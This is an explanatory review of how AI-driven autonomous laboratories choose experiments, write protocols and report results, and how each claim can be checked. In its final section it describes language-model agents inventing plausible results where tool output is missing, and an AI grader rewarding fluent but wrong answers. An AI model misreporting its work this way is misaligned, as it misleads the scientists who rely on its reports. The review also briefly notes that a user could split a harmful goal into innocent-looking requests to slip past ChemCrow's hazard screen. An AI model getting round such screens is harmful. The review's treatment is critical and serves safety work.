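# Checking the Conclusions of AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories

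## What autonomous laboratories do and what they claim

An autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, uses software to choose, run and interpret experiments with little human intervention. The software, which in recent systems is often a large language model, directs robots and automated instruments that do the physical work. These laboratories have studied yeast genes, tuned enzyme assays, searched for catalysts and battery materials, and written data into DNA. They produce samples, measurements and claims, which are statements that the system presents as established, for example that a named compound now exists or that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme.

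An autonomous laboratory's robots can work without fault even when the claims about its results go beyond the data. The best-known case is A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper later received a correction.

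### One turn of the loop

In ordinary laboratory automation, a scientist sets up a sequence of operations, machines carry it out, and the scientist analyses the results. In an autonomous laboratory, the interpreted result of one experiment determines the next without a human decision in between. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) adds that the computer has to learn from the results and use that knowledge in the next cycle. Much of the scientist's work during setup and analysis was checking, most of it informal, and an autonomous laboratory keeps only the checks that somebody has built in.

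The cycle begins with the choice of an experiment. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* gives one rule from early work on yeast, which is to choose the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses. Other systems choose the settings they predict will score highest. A chemist would also ask whether the experiment was safe and whether somebody had already done it.

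The plan then has to be turned into machine instructions, and steps can be left out. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, divides its work among several agents, which are language models that plan steps and carry them out using tools such as databases, code or instruments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a genetic test whose written plan was to mix the reagents, incubate them and read the fluorescence. The plan didn't mention closing the tube lids, which a technician would do without being told. The agent that wrote the code added a command to close them, without which the liquid would have evaporated. It also corrected its own draft, which lacked a reagent transfer. Otherwise the heating block and the fluorescence reader would have run on empty wells, which a technician would probably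 have noticed.

During a run, a person at the bench sees spills, odd colours and powder stuck to a funnel. A-Lab halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and alerts a graduate student, who can log in and look through the cameras. This covers faults that stop the machinery, but not a vial filled with the wrong white powder, which would not cause a jam.

Instruments measure the sample and produce a signal, such as a fluorescence value, the cloudiness of a yeast culture or, for solids, an X-ray diffraction pattern, whose peaks reflect how the atoms are arranged in a crystal. People used to check blanks and controls to judge whether a signal was trustworthy, and a designer can write those into the protocol.

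Interpretation is harder to write down. In AutoDNA's genetic test, the user had entered the rule that a fluorescence value above 3,000 counts as positive, and the software reported five of the eight samples as positive. A human had supplied the interpretation. When the software has to interpret a signal itself, it chooses among the explanations its model contains. An experienced scientist would ask what else could have produced the signal, but the software can look for an answer only within that set.

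The last step is the decision to continue, change course, stop or announce a result. When AutoDNA's agents tuned a method for building DNA strands, they changed the washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised several concentrations until the yield per added letter reached 98.01%. They then shortened the reaction, the yield fell to 97.79%, and they stopped. A person reading those numbers might have asked whether the 0.22-percentage-point difference exceeded the ordinary scatter between repeats. Gel analysis of one strand made after the optimisation gave an average yield of 97.7% per added letter.

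### The main kinds of system

The Robot Scientist lineage starts with Adam, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005 to study gene function in baker's yeast. Adam looked for the genes behind known yeast enzymes that nobody had matched to a gene. Its software found candidates by comparing yeast genes with genes for the same enzymes in other organisms. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients should alter the growth of a strain that lacked the candidate gene. The robots grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, and the software judged from the growth curves whether the hypothesis held. Adam could start up to 1,000 such experiments a day. Sparkes and colleagues report that it generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses, and that it was designed so that people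 only had to supply yeast strains and consumables. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls Adam the main conceptual ancestor of today's AI scientists because it reasoned from hypotheses, and traces efficient closed-loop experimentation to a separate tradition of self-driving laboratories.

Robots in that other tradition need no hypothesis about causes. Many use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a score for every untried combination of settings, with an uncertainty, and the algorithm uses both to choose the next trial. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* lists a 2021 system that optimised an enzyme assay after testing only 7% of the possible combinations. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a robot started from the measured heat tolerance of six proteins, searched among 1,352 that it could assemble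 from DNA fragments, and found versions that withstood temperatures at least 12 °C higher, according to Chemistry World's *Autonomous platform engineers enhanced proteins*. The mobile robotic chemist of 2020 also belongs to this tradition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its task as searching a ten-dimensional space of photocatalysts. In all of these systems, people fix the ingredients and the score beforehand, so the resulting claim applies only to those ingredients and that score.

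Tool-using agents accept a goal in plain language. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry*, define them as language models with a set of tools for interacting with their surroundings. The founding examples in chemistry are ChemCrow and Coscientist, both from 2023. ChemCrow equips a language model with expert chemistry tools. Coscientist uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as a planner. According to *AutoLabs*, the planner breaks a synthesis goal into parts, retrieves hardware documentation and sends commands to remote laboratories and liquid-handling robots. These agents also write up their work in prose, which can include statements that did not come from any instrument.

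A-Lab makes inorganic solids. Its robots mix and mill powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product by X-ray diffraction. An AI agent interprets the scans and proposes the next round. The baked powder may contain several phases (distinct crystalline substances), whose overlapping diffraction patterns the analysis has to separate. Scientific American reports that the laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and that people still set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next.

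The Shanghai team published AutoDNA, one of the newest of these systems, in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports that it used 11,382 instrument operations to write a message into DNA and read it back without error. The preprint of July 2025 described an earlier version of the run in more detail. In that version, the message was a 46-byte sentence spread over 78 short strands, and the cycle took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 steps, with no manual intervention apart from refilling reagents. 中村 adds that people also replace consumables and maintain the machines, and that the system can do this only with equipment people have prepared for it. Unlike in most research, the right answer was known in advance, so comparing the decoded sentence with the original was enough to check whether the whole chain had worked.

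The yeast system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, on which King also worked, had no such answer key. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A logic-based learning program extracted 735 rules from them, and a regression against measured metabolite levels turned the rules into 1,933 hypotheses, each linking an amino acid to a trait such as resistance to a chemical. The team used language models only after this, to design experiments and write them as machine-readable protocols. People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried scripts and data between computers that had no network connection, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety.

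The team reports that, across the nine hypotheses it tested, the effect on resistance went in the predicted direction in three cases, went in the opposite direction in three, and was inconclusive in three. The most successful prediction concerned caffeine, which cut yeast growth by 53.4% on its own. Adding the amino acid arginine reduced growth by a further 19.0% per millimolar, far more than arginine did without caffeine. Alanine, the amino acid chosen as a negative control, also worsened caffeine's effect, but less than arginine did, so the team considers the effect specific to arginine.

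### A ladder of claims

"It worked" can mean different things in these reports, from a robot arm completing its movements to an explanation of why yeast tolerates an acid. The claims can be ranked on six levels. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory is trying to make an oxide X by heating powders of two simpler oxides, A and B, and that its software reports success at 900 °C.

1. *Execution: the robots carried out the step.* The command log records what the software ordered. To show that two grams of A went into the crucible and that the powder reached 900 °C, the laboratory needs a reading from a balance and one from a thermometer near the sample.
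2. *Signal: the instrument measured something real.* A perfect heating record is compatible with two powders that lay side by side and never reacted. What has to come on top is a diffraction pattern whose peaks stand clear of the background and differ from those of A, B and the empty sample holder.
3. *Identity: the product is X.* New peaks show that something formed. If a known oxide Y has nearly the same atomic arrangement as X, its peaks will fall at nearly the same angles. The laboratory has to test Y, and mixtures of known substances, against the same pattern, and may have to measure which elements sit in the grains.
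4. *Novelty: nobody has made X before.* No measurement on the sample can settle this. It takes a search of databases and older papers, in which X may appear under another name or with a slightly different structure.
5. *Optimum: 900 °C is the best temperature.* A single success has nothing to stand against. If 900 °C gives 80% X and 850 °C gives 77%, while repeats at one temperature differ by five points, the order of the two is still open.
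6. *Mechanism: X forms because A melts and dissolves B.* The yield might rise with temperature in just the same way if atoms simply moved faster through solid grains. Only an experiment on which the two explanations disagree can help, such as cooling a sample halfway through and looking for frozen melt.

The claims are only loosely ordered near the top, since a laboratory can look for the best recipe for a compound that chemists have known for a century. But evidence for one claim is never a substitute for evidence for the next.

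AutoDNA's 11,382 operations are an execution claim, and a solid one, because the recovered sentence is good evidence that the steps behind it worked. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, from OpenAI and the automation company Ginkgo Bioworks, makes a claim near the fifth rung. Scientific American reports that their system, after more than 36,000 different reactions, made proteins at a cost 40% below a published benchmark. This is a narrower claim than having reached the lowest possible cost.

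In one case, Adam detected a real effect but, according to Sparkes and colleagues, explained it incorrectly. One of its hypotheses was that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. Adam ran growth assays with 11 nutrients that should affect a strain without that enzyme, and the results fitted the hypothesis. But the gene also encodes part of a protein kinase, a regulator that influences metabolism broadly, and losing that regulator could have produced the same growth curves. Adam's model of metabolism did not include kinase control, so its software could not generate this alternative explanation. Sparkes and colleagues allow that the gene may encode both.

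### Errors, confidence and the cost of a closed loop

A false positive is a wrong claim that the system reports as true. A false negative is a true finding that the system rejects or overlooks. An overconfident conclusion is a claim stated with more certainty than the evidence supports, even if the claim turns out to be true. For example, even if YIL033C does encode a glutaminase, Adam's growth data did not establish this, because they also fitted the rival explanation.

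Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out right. In symbols, a system is calibrated if

P(claim is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every level *p* that it uses. Of all the claims it makes at 90% confidence, nine in ten should hold.

High overall accuracy does not guarantee that a laboratory's confidence in its claimed successes is justified. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory attempts 100 new compounds and makes 20. Its analysis correctly identifies 18 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures, so it is right 90% of the time. But it mistakes the other eight failures for successes, so the laboratory announces 26 compounds, of which it made only 18, or 69%. If it attaches 90% confidence to each claim, it is overconfident. More ambitious targets make this worse, because real successes become rarer while the failures keep producing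 false ones.

In a closed loop, software chooses the next experiment from its interpretation of the last one, whereas in a conventional laboratory a person would usually read that interpretation first. If the software mistakes Y for X at 900 °C, it will run more experiments near 900 °C and count each as a success, because its analysis still doesn't include Y as an option. Suppose the chance of a wrong identification is one in ten. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a thousand, and three agreeing results would be strong evidence. If all three errors share one cause, the chance stays at one in ten however often the robots repeat the run. At A-Lab's pace, many agreeing results can accumulate before a person looks at the first.

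False negatives are harder to notice, because a loop that has ruled out a region collects no more data there. The Chalmers system generated a hypothesis about the amino acid proline and formic acid, found that earlier runs already contained the relevant measurements, and moved the new experiment down its list. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes the stored data as contradicting the hypothesis, but the table that Brunnsåker and colleagues published lists the outcome as inconclusive. Reusing old data saves money, and that decision may well have been sensible, but "no clear effect" could easily be treated as "no effect" this way.

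A loop can also correct itself if its measurements can contradict its predictions. After another prediction failed at Chalmers, the researchers fed the new metabolite data back into the software, which ranked compounds that might better explain resistance to formic acid. Aminoadipate, an intermediate in lysine metabolism, ranked near the top. In the next experiment, growth under formic acid improved by about 7% for each millimolar of aminoadipate added. But the level of aminoadipate inside the cells moved in the opposite direction from the prediction, so the mechanism behind the measured protective effect is still unknown.

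A logged output is the system's own record of its actions, data, scores and conclusions. A certified result is a claim that a party independent of the system has confirmed, with its scope and uncertainty stated.

Robot scientists keep good logs, and *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* describes comprehensive records as a natural by-product of the way they work. Many newer systems share less. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, most of them purely computational, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Even a complete log can contain a wrong conclusion, as Adam's did for YIL033C, so confirmation has to come from elsewhere. AutoDNA's report of the cancer-linked mutation KRAS G13D in a DNA sample had such confirmation, because clinical testing had already found the same mutation,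 according to Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*. Sparkes and colleagues report that people checked three of Adam's twelve conclusions by hand and found support in the literature for six more, which leaves three resting on Adam's own experiments. Later summaries suggest a stronger record. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, states that Adam's conclusions "were subsequently confirmed by manual experiments".

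## Checking the plan before the robot runs it

A protocol is the full list of instructions for one experiment: what goes into each vial, in what amount and order, and what the machines do to it afterwards. In many autonomous laboratories, an agent writes the protocol. A mistake caught before the robot runs the protocol wastes no material. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a false statement in text is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

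According to *PRISM* (2026), which proposes simulating protocols before running them, language models often write procedures that lack parameters, contain physically impossible steps, or put steps in the wrong order. An agent might call for stirring without giving a speed, put 3 mL of liquid into a 2 mL vial, or cap a vial before adding the last reagent. Wrong amounts are harder to spot, because a step that adds 100 µL looks as sensible as one that adds 20 µL.

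Steps that are acceptable individually can also be dangerous together. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, compare this to code with no syntax errors that still fails when run. An agent can follow every step of a synthesis correctly and produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected.

### Unsafe plans and uninformative plans

A safe plan can still fail to answer the research question. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a catalyst speeds up a reaction, and the agent's plan puts the catalyst in every vial. The robot will run the plan without an accident, but the laboratory will have no catalyst-free vial for comparison. A hazard screen would pass this plan, but it would reject one with excellent controls that heats a volatile solvent in a sealed vial.

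*AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes liquid-handling robots as "biologically blind" because they execute whatever code they receive without information about the test's purpose. A protocol can therefore pass every syntax check and still feed worthless data into the loop. One precaution is to write down, before the run, which result would support the hypothesis and which would count against it, then confirm that the plan includes the samples needed to tell them apart.

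Checking the plan cannot catch every failure. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), Coscientist wrote code for analysing a caffeine sample at a remote laboratory. The code was valid and ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample.

### AutoLabs: which check removes which error

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built AutoLabs to write protocols for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in racks of vials. *AutoLabs*, published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026, reports the effect of switching each part of the system on and off.

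The user talks to a supervisor agent, which delegates work to five others. They clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add processing steps such as heating, and write the final steps in a fixed format. Another agent then checks the draft. Rule-based code converts the result into the robot's file format, and a person reviews it before the robot runs it. Gihan Panapitiya, the lead author, told R&D World that the team started with a single agent and moved to several because a model tends to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grows.

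The calculation agent can call four small Python programs, including one that calculates how much of two chemicals will give a solution of a certain concentration. Code does arithmetic more reliably than a language model, but the programs still need correct inputs. The paper is inconsistent about where the inputs come from. Its results section describes a database of molecular weights from PubChem, a public source of chemical data, while its methods section describes asking a language model for both molecular weights and densities.

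AutoLabs has two forms of self-check. The guided form uses seven prompts, each covering one known type of mistake, such as inconsistent units, missing delays or the wrong plate. The unguided form uses one prompt to have a model look for any mistake, and the model may revise the steps up to five times. Both rely on a language model's judgement. The hardware limits are also written into a prompt, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee compliance.

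The team tested the system on five experiments, from simple calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to a set of timed reactions across two plates. People wrote a reference protocol of 6 to 21 steps for each experiment. The five agent designs used one or several agents, running on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini or a mixture of the two. Each design ran in four versions: alone, with the calculation programs, and with those programs plus one of two forms of self-check. Each of the resulting 20 configurations ran ten times. Whenever an agent asked a question, it received a stock reply to use its best judgement.

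Two scores measure the results. The first compares the steps with the reference protocol:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the agent's steps that match a reference step, and *R* is the share of reference steps that the agent produced. The second score, the normalised error, compares the amounts in the vials:

nRMSE = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*x*_agent − *x*_reference)² ] / (*x*_max − *x*_min)

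The sum runs over all *N* combinations of a chemical and a vial, and the denominator is the range of the reference amounts. A score of 0.03 therefore means a typical error of 3% of that range.

| Component | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Error in amounts fell by 75% with one agent and 83% with several | Agents split water into several additions, against instructions |
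| Calculation programs | Amounts in the two experiments that make esters | Amounts in the experiment with ammonia solution |
| Guided self-checks | Choice of steps | Redundant water additions in one mixed-model configuration |
| Unguided self-checks | Error in amounts fell by 37% for the simplest design and by over 50% for the others | Choice of steps, again because of extra water additions |
| Retrieval of three similar past protocols | F1 rose by 0.044 on average in one configuration | F1 fell by 0.024 in another, and its normalised error rose by 0.028 |

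The largest gain came from the reasoning model. One experiment required a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate, and the agents without a reasoning model treated it as the pure chemical. A robot following such a plan would have added about a hundredth of the intended amount. The unguided check also used o3-mini, so part of its benefit probably came from adding a stronger model to a weaker system, as the paper notes.

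The program for calculating concentrations worked as designed on the ammonia solution, but the agent had entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". Retrieval had a similar weakness, since old protocols can contain details that don't apply to the new one. The *AutoLabs* preprint of September 2025 emphasised the gains from retrieval, and the journal version added that retrieval made one configuration worse.

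Whether the agents left out a step depended heavily on how the user worded the request. They left out cooling the samples to 25 °C at the end about half the time when the user didn't mention it, but almost never when the user did. A laboratory could avoid this error by adding the cooling step in code whenever a protocol includes heating.

Neither score measures how much an error matters. The paper's main result is an F1 above 0.89 on difficult syntheses that use several plates. If *P* and *R* are both 0.89, a protocol with 21 reference steps lacks about two of them and contains about two others that don't belong. The errors could be harmless, such as extra additions of water, or they could include a missing cooling step. The normalised error can also be low when a mistake is serious, because doubling a tiny dose of catalyst hardly changes it.

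There is less physical evidence. The robot's software accepted all the final system's files for the four easier experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. Files from sessions with a human expert passed a simulation, in which the robot's arms stay still, for all five experiments. Big Kahuna physically carried out only the two simplest. These are execution claims on the ladder of claims, and they come from one instrument in one laboratory. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) goes further and states that AutoLabs succeeded "in every instance" and performs nearly as well as a scientist well trained on the robot. The journal article is more careful and describes itself as a case study.

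Models newer than GPT-4o and o3-mini would probably misread fewer concentrations, but the lab would still need correct inputs to the calculation programs and hardware limits that the agent cannot ignore.

### Screening for hazards

AutoLabs mostly checks whether a protocol is correct. ChemCrow, described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), already had three separate safety tools. One compares the requested molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops the agent if it finds a match. Another checks whether PubChem classifies the molecule as explosive. Both run automatically when a user asks for a synthesis. The third summarises the dangers of handling the substance, and GPT-4 is allowed to fill gaps in the database from its own knowledge if it says so.

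Bran and colleagues illustrate the first tool with ChemCrow's refusal of a request involving a controlled chemical. One refusal shows that the tool works, but not how often someone could get around it. A list contains only the molecules that somebody thought to add. Tang and colleagues also warn that a user could split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, which checking one molecule at a time would miss. The later journal version of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes a broader rule, under which the agent stops if it judges the proposed reaction dangerous. This rule relies partly on fixed code and partly on instructions in the prompt.

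Coscientist ran its calculations in an isolated software container, which protected the user's computer but didn't guard against a bad chemical plan. In one experiment, Coscientist used a nonexistent command name for a heating and shaking module, then looked up the documentation and corrected the name. That error was fairly harmless because a robot can't execute a nonexistent command, but it could have executed a real command with the wrong temperature.

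A language model might recognise dangers that no list contains. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 models recognise laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory situations. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55%. But when the models had to list the hazards in a described situation themselves, the best score was 67.85%, by GPT-4o-mini.

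GPT-4o-mini had an advantage because it wrote longer lists, which were more likely to include the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. Averaged over the models, scores were about 70% for the most common hazards, but only 53% for improper operation and 56% for the most likely accidents. The last two categories matter most for checking a protocol, because they concern what could go wrong in a particular procedure.

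The models tended to concentrate on hazards that seemed severe and neglect others. They also made chemistry errors, as when GPT-4o assumed that two liver poisons would amplify each other because they were similar, although their effects only add up. ChemCrow's tools gave inconsistent gains, and a standard retrieval system often lowered the scores, much as retrieval did in one AutoLabs configuration. Additional training on safety material substantially improved the smaller models.

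The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so its 70% ceiling may not apply to the models of late 2026. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether models that process images can both recognise a hazard and plan safely around it. It includes problems that a text-only test leaves out, such as transparent glassware, which is hard to see.

Even a much better model may be inadequate as the only check. Suppose a protocol contains five hazards and the model has a 90% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it detects all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Fixed rules should therefore cover every danger that somebody can state in advance, and the model should serve as an additional check that can flag problems but can't override the rules.

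### An order for the checks

The checks work best in an order that puts cheap and exact ones first.

1. *Units and mass balance.* Code converts every quantity to common units and recalculates how much of each chemical ends up in each vial.
2. *Hardware limits.* Code compares volumes, temperatures and speeds with what the vials and machines can handle.
3. *Hazard screen.* Code looks up restricted substances and incompatible combinations, and a model looks for dangers that the lists don't cover.
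4. *Simulation or dry run.* Software plays through the whole sequence to find collisions, overfilled vials and steps in the wrong order.
5. *Human approval.* A person reviews the steps that nobody can undo, such as using up the only sample or heating a sealed vessel.

Checking the amounts comes first because the other checks depend on them. The correct volume may be too large for the vial, and a mixture may be hazardous only above a certain concentration.

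*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system, VERID, that enforces the second and third checks as part of the fourth. Its digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, contains rules about container volumes, clearances, maximum shaking speeds and chemical compatibility. If a protocol breaks a rule in simulation, the robot doesn't receive it. This is stronger than putting the limits in a prompt, as AutoLabs does, because separate code enforces the rules even if the agent doesn't follow them. It still depends on people having written the right rules.

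A repaired plan should go back to the first check. IBM's RoboRXN platform, which carried out ChemCrow's syntheses, can reject a procedure for having too little solvent, and ChemCrow then revises the procedure until the platform accepts it. Adding solvent fixes the hardware problem, but it dilutes the reagents and may slow the reaction. The four syntheses that Bran and colleagues report still gave the expected compounds.

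A dilution shows why the first check needs to track the chemical as well as the volume. Suppose that a laboratory needs 1,000 µL of a caffeine solution at 1 mM, or one millimole per litre. The bottle on the shelf contains 10 mg/mL, and the agent misreads this as 10 mM. It uses the standard dilution formula:

*V* = (1 mM × 1,000 µL) / 10 mM = 100 µL

So the agent plans to mix 100 µL from the bottle with 900 µL of water. But caffeine has a molar mass of 194 g/mol, so 10 mg/mL is 51.5 mM. The correct volume is 1,000 / 51.5, or 19.4 µL, with 980.6 µL of water. The agent's plan would give a 5.15 mM solution, about five times too strong.

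| Check | What it finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume only | 100 µL + 900 µL = 1,000 µL | Passes |
| Units and mass balance | 1.0 mg of caffeine planned, 0.19 mg required | Rejects the plan |
| Hardware limits | Both volumes suit the pipette and the vial | Would pass |
| Hazard screen | A small amount of dilute caffeine in water | Would pass |
| Simulation | All movements are possible | Would pass |
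| Human approval | Round numbers that add up correctly | Might well pass |

The mass balance reveals the error only if it uses the concentration in the laboratory's inventory. If it uses the "10 mM" in the agent's plan, it repeats the mistake and the wrong volume appears correct. An agent that checks its own work may also miss the error, since it may misread the label in the same way twice. This caffeine solution would hurt no one, but every conclusion about the effect of 1 mM caffeine would be wrong.

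### What human approval costs and what it prevents

ChemCrow asks the user for permission before it launches a synthesis, and AutoLabs requires a person to review the protocol. In the AutoLabs study, one expert improved the results in most experiments by answering the agents' questions and correcting their mistakes, but also overlooked errors, including missing stirring speeds and caps on the wrong plate. Three people without a chemistry background were supposed to answer questions but not correct mistakes. On the easier experiments, their protocols were less accurate than those the agents produced alone. Four people are too few for a general estimate, but the results suggest that people should focus on the purpose and dangers of an experiment and let code check details such as caps.

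People may approve a plan without much scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 30% rated their trust in suggestions from language models at three or higher out of five.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on what could go wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is still harmful after the automatic checks, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review, including the time the robot stands idle. Approval pays for itself when

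*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

In an invented case, *p* is 1 in 500 and *q* is one half. If the possible loss is a $50,000 instrument, each review is worth $50, which could pay for a short look by an expert. For a $5 vial, it is worth half a cent. Injuries are hard to express in dollars, and the risk of one justifies a review even when *p* is very small. Zhou and colleagues cite 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024. These figures include accidents outside laboratories and do not show how many accidents a review would have prevented.

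The delay from reviewing a plan can be short compared with the time that automation saves. PNNL reports that a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to design an experiment for Big Kahuna by hand, so an hour spent reviewing a finished draft adds little. But a person who spent one minute approving each run separately would need almost 17 hours to get through a day's experiments at Adam's top rate of 1,000 a day.

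A sensible compromise is to approve a range of experiments once, such as all combinations of certain chemicals below a certain temperature and volume. Code can then let the loop run freely within that range and require new approval for any plan outside it, so people don't have to review routine runs. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that ordinary laboratory safety assumes a trained person is present to notice a runaway reaction. Where nobody will be in the room to step in, the approved range has to be narrower.

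## Checking the agent's account of its own work

After a run, the agent uses a language model to write up what it did and found, working from text. In ChemCrow, as Bran and colleagues describe it, the model names a tool and an input, a program runs the tool and returns the output as text, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model can misread an output, or write something plausible where an output is missing.

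Even an accurate output can mislead. ChemCrow's robot tool returns a success message as soon as it has launched the list of actions. A reader who sees "success" in the agent's report could easily think the flask contains the product.

### How chemists and GPT-4 graded ChemCrow

Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4. They told GPT-4 to act as an expert chemist but gave it no tools. The tasks covered planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. In one, the systems had to find a molecule similar to paracetamol but without a certain chemical group, give its price, and plan a way to make it if it cost more than $200 or nobody sold it. Four expert chemists scored each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness, and chose the answer they preferred.

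Bran and colleagues tried to keep the chemists who graded the answers from knowing which system had written each one. They shuffled the order and put ChemCrow's output through an extra summarising step, because its usual format would have identified it. They also drew the molecules mentioned in the answers. This was difficult for some of GPT-4's answers, in which the name of a substance didn't match the description of how to make it, so the chemists were partly grading someone's interpretation of those answers.

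The chemists preferred ChemCrow. Ramos and colleagues report an accuracy score of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. The study's journal version reports similar reasoning scores for the two systems, which makes sense because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on memory.

Another copy of GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, graded the same answers as a teacher would. On average, it gave higher grades to the answers GPT-4 produced on its own. EvaluatorGPT and the chemists disagreed about Takemoto's catalyst, a known compound that helps a reaction produce mainly one of two mirror-image molecules. ChemCrow proposed to make it in one step from two pieces. GPT-4 proposed six steps, some of which needlessly added and removed protecting groups, and its route did not lead to the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT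 still gave GPT-4 the higher grade and wrote that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". IBM's robot made the catalyst in one step, which supports the chemists' judgment.

Part of the disagreement came from the instructions. The chemists scored the correctness of the chemistry, while EvaluatorGPT had to judge only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thinking was correct. But a route that doesn't reach its target should fail that test too. Bran and colleagues conclude that EvaluatorGPT lacked the knowledge to notice the errors and relied on how fluent and complete an answer looked. GPT-4 had written one of the two answers, so EvaluatorGPT probably shared GPT-4's gaps in knowledge.

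Bran and colleagues also ran one task five times to see whether ChemCrow's answers varied. The task was to predict what a compound with a triple bond turns into under each of two palladium catalysts. ChemCrow's prediction tool gave the right products every time. In two runs, however, the model misread the second product's formula as having a double bond in its side chain, which has only single bonds. It then explained a difference between the catalysts that didn't exist. Someone who saw only one of the three good runs would have missed this error.

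These results are for a model from 2023. Current models are better at chemistry, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a grader would be wrong today.

### The compounds ChemCrow made

The four compounds IBM's robot made for ChemCrow were the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts, named after Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. Bran and colleagues note that a person with access to the same tools could probably have got the same result, so ChemCrow's contribution was to coordinate the tools.

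To check the products, chemists separated a sample of each reaction mixture and measured the masses of the molecules in it. For DEET, they expected a signal at 192 and found one at 192.14. The signals for Schreiner's catalyst (501 expected, 501.02 found) and Ricci's catalyst (421 expected, 421.08 found) also matched the expected values.

The entry for Takemoto's catalyst seems to contain an error. It lists 413 as the expected value for the molecule with an added proton, and 413.14 as the measured one. But 413.14 is the mass of the molecule without the proton, so the signal should have been near 414.14. The mistake is probably in the write-up rather than in the synthesis, but a reader would need the original spectrum to be sure.

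Four matching masses would show that molecules of the right weight were present, but not how much of each there was, and Bran and colleagues give no yields for these four products. A molecule and its mirror image also have the same mass, so measuring it can't distinguish them. This matters for Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts because chemists use them to favour one mirror-image product.

In another experiment, the user asked for a new molecule that absorbs light most strongly at 369 nm, in the ultraviolet. ChemCrow cleaned a data set, trained a statistical model on it and proposed a candidate. Chemists made the molecule in two steps and confirmed its structure. It absorbed most strongly at 336 nm, 33 nm (9%) below the requested value.

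Bran and colleagues describe this as approximately the desired property. Whether that description is fair depends on how close a simpler method would have come. If most molecules in the data set absorbed within 30 nm of the target, choosing one at random would usually have done better. Setting a tolerance before anyone measures the sample avoids this argument. An agent told to accept only results within 20 nm would have had to report that its new molecule had missed the target.

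### Coscientist's two couplings

Boiko and colleagues tested Coscientist on the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two reactions that use palladium to join carbon-containing molecules. They gave it a liquid-handling robot and stock solutions of possible ingredients. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's code. A person moved the plates but made no decisions about the chemistry.

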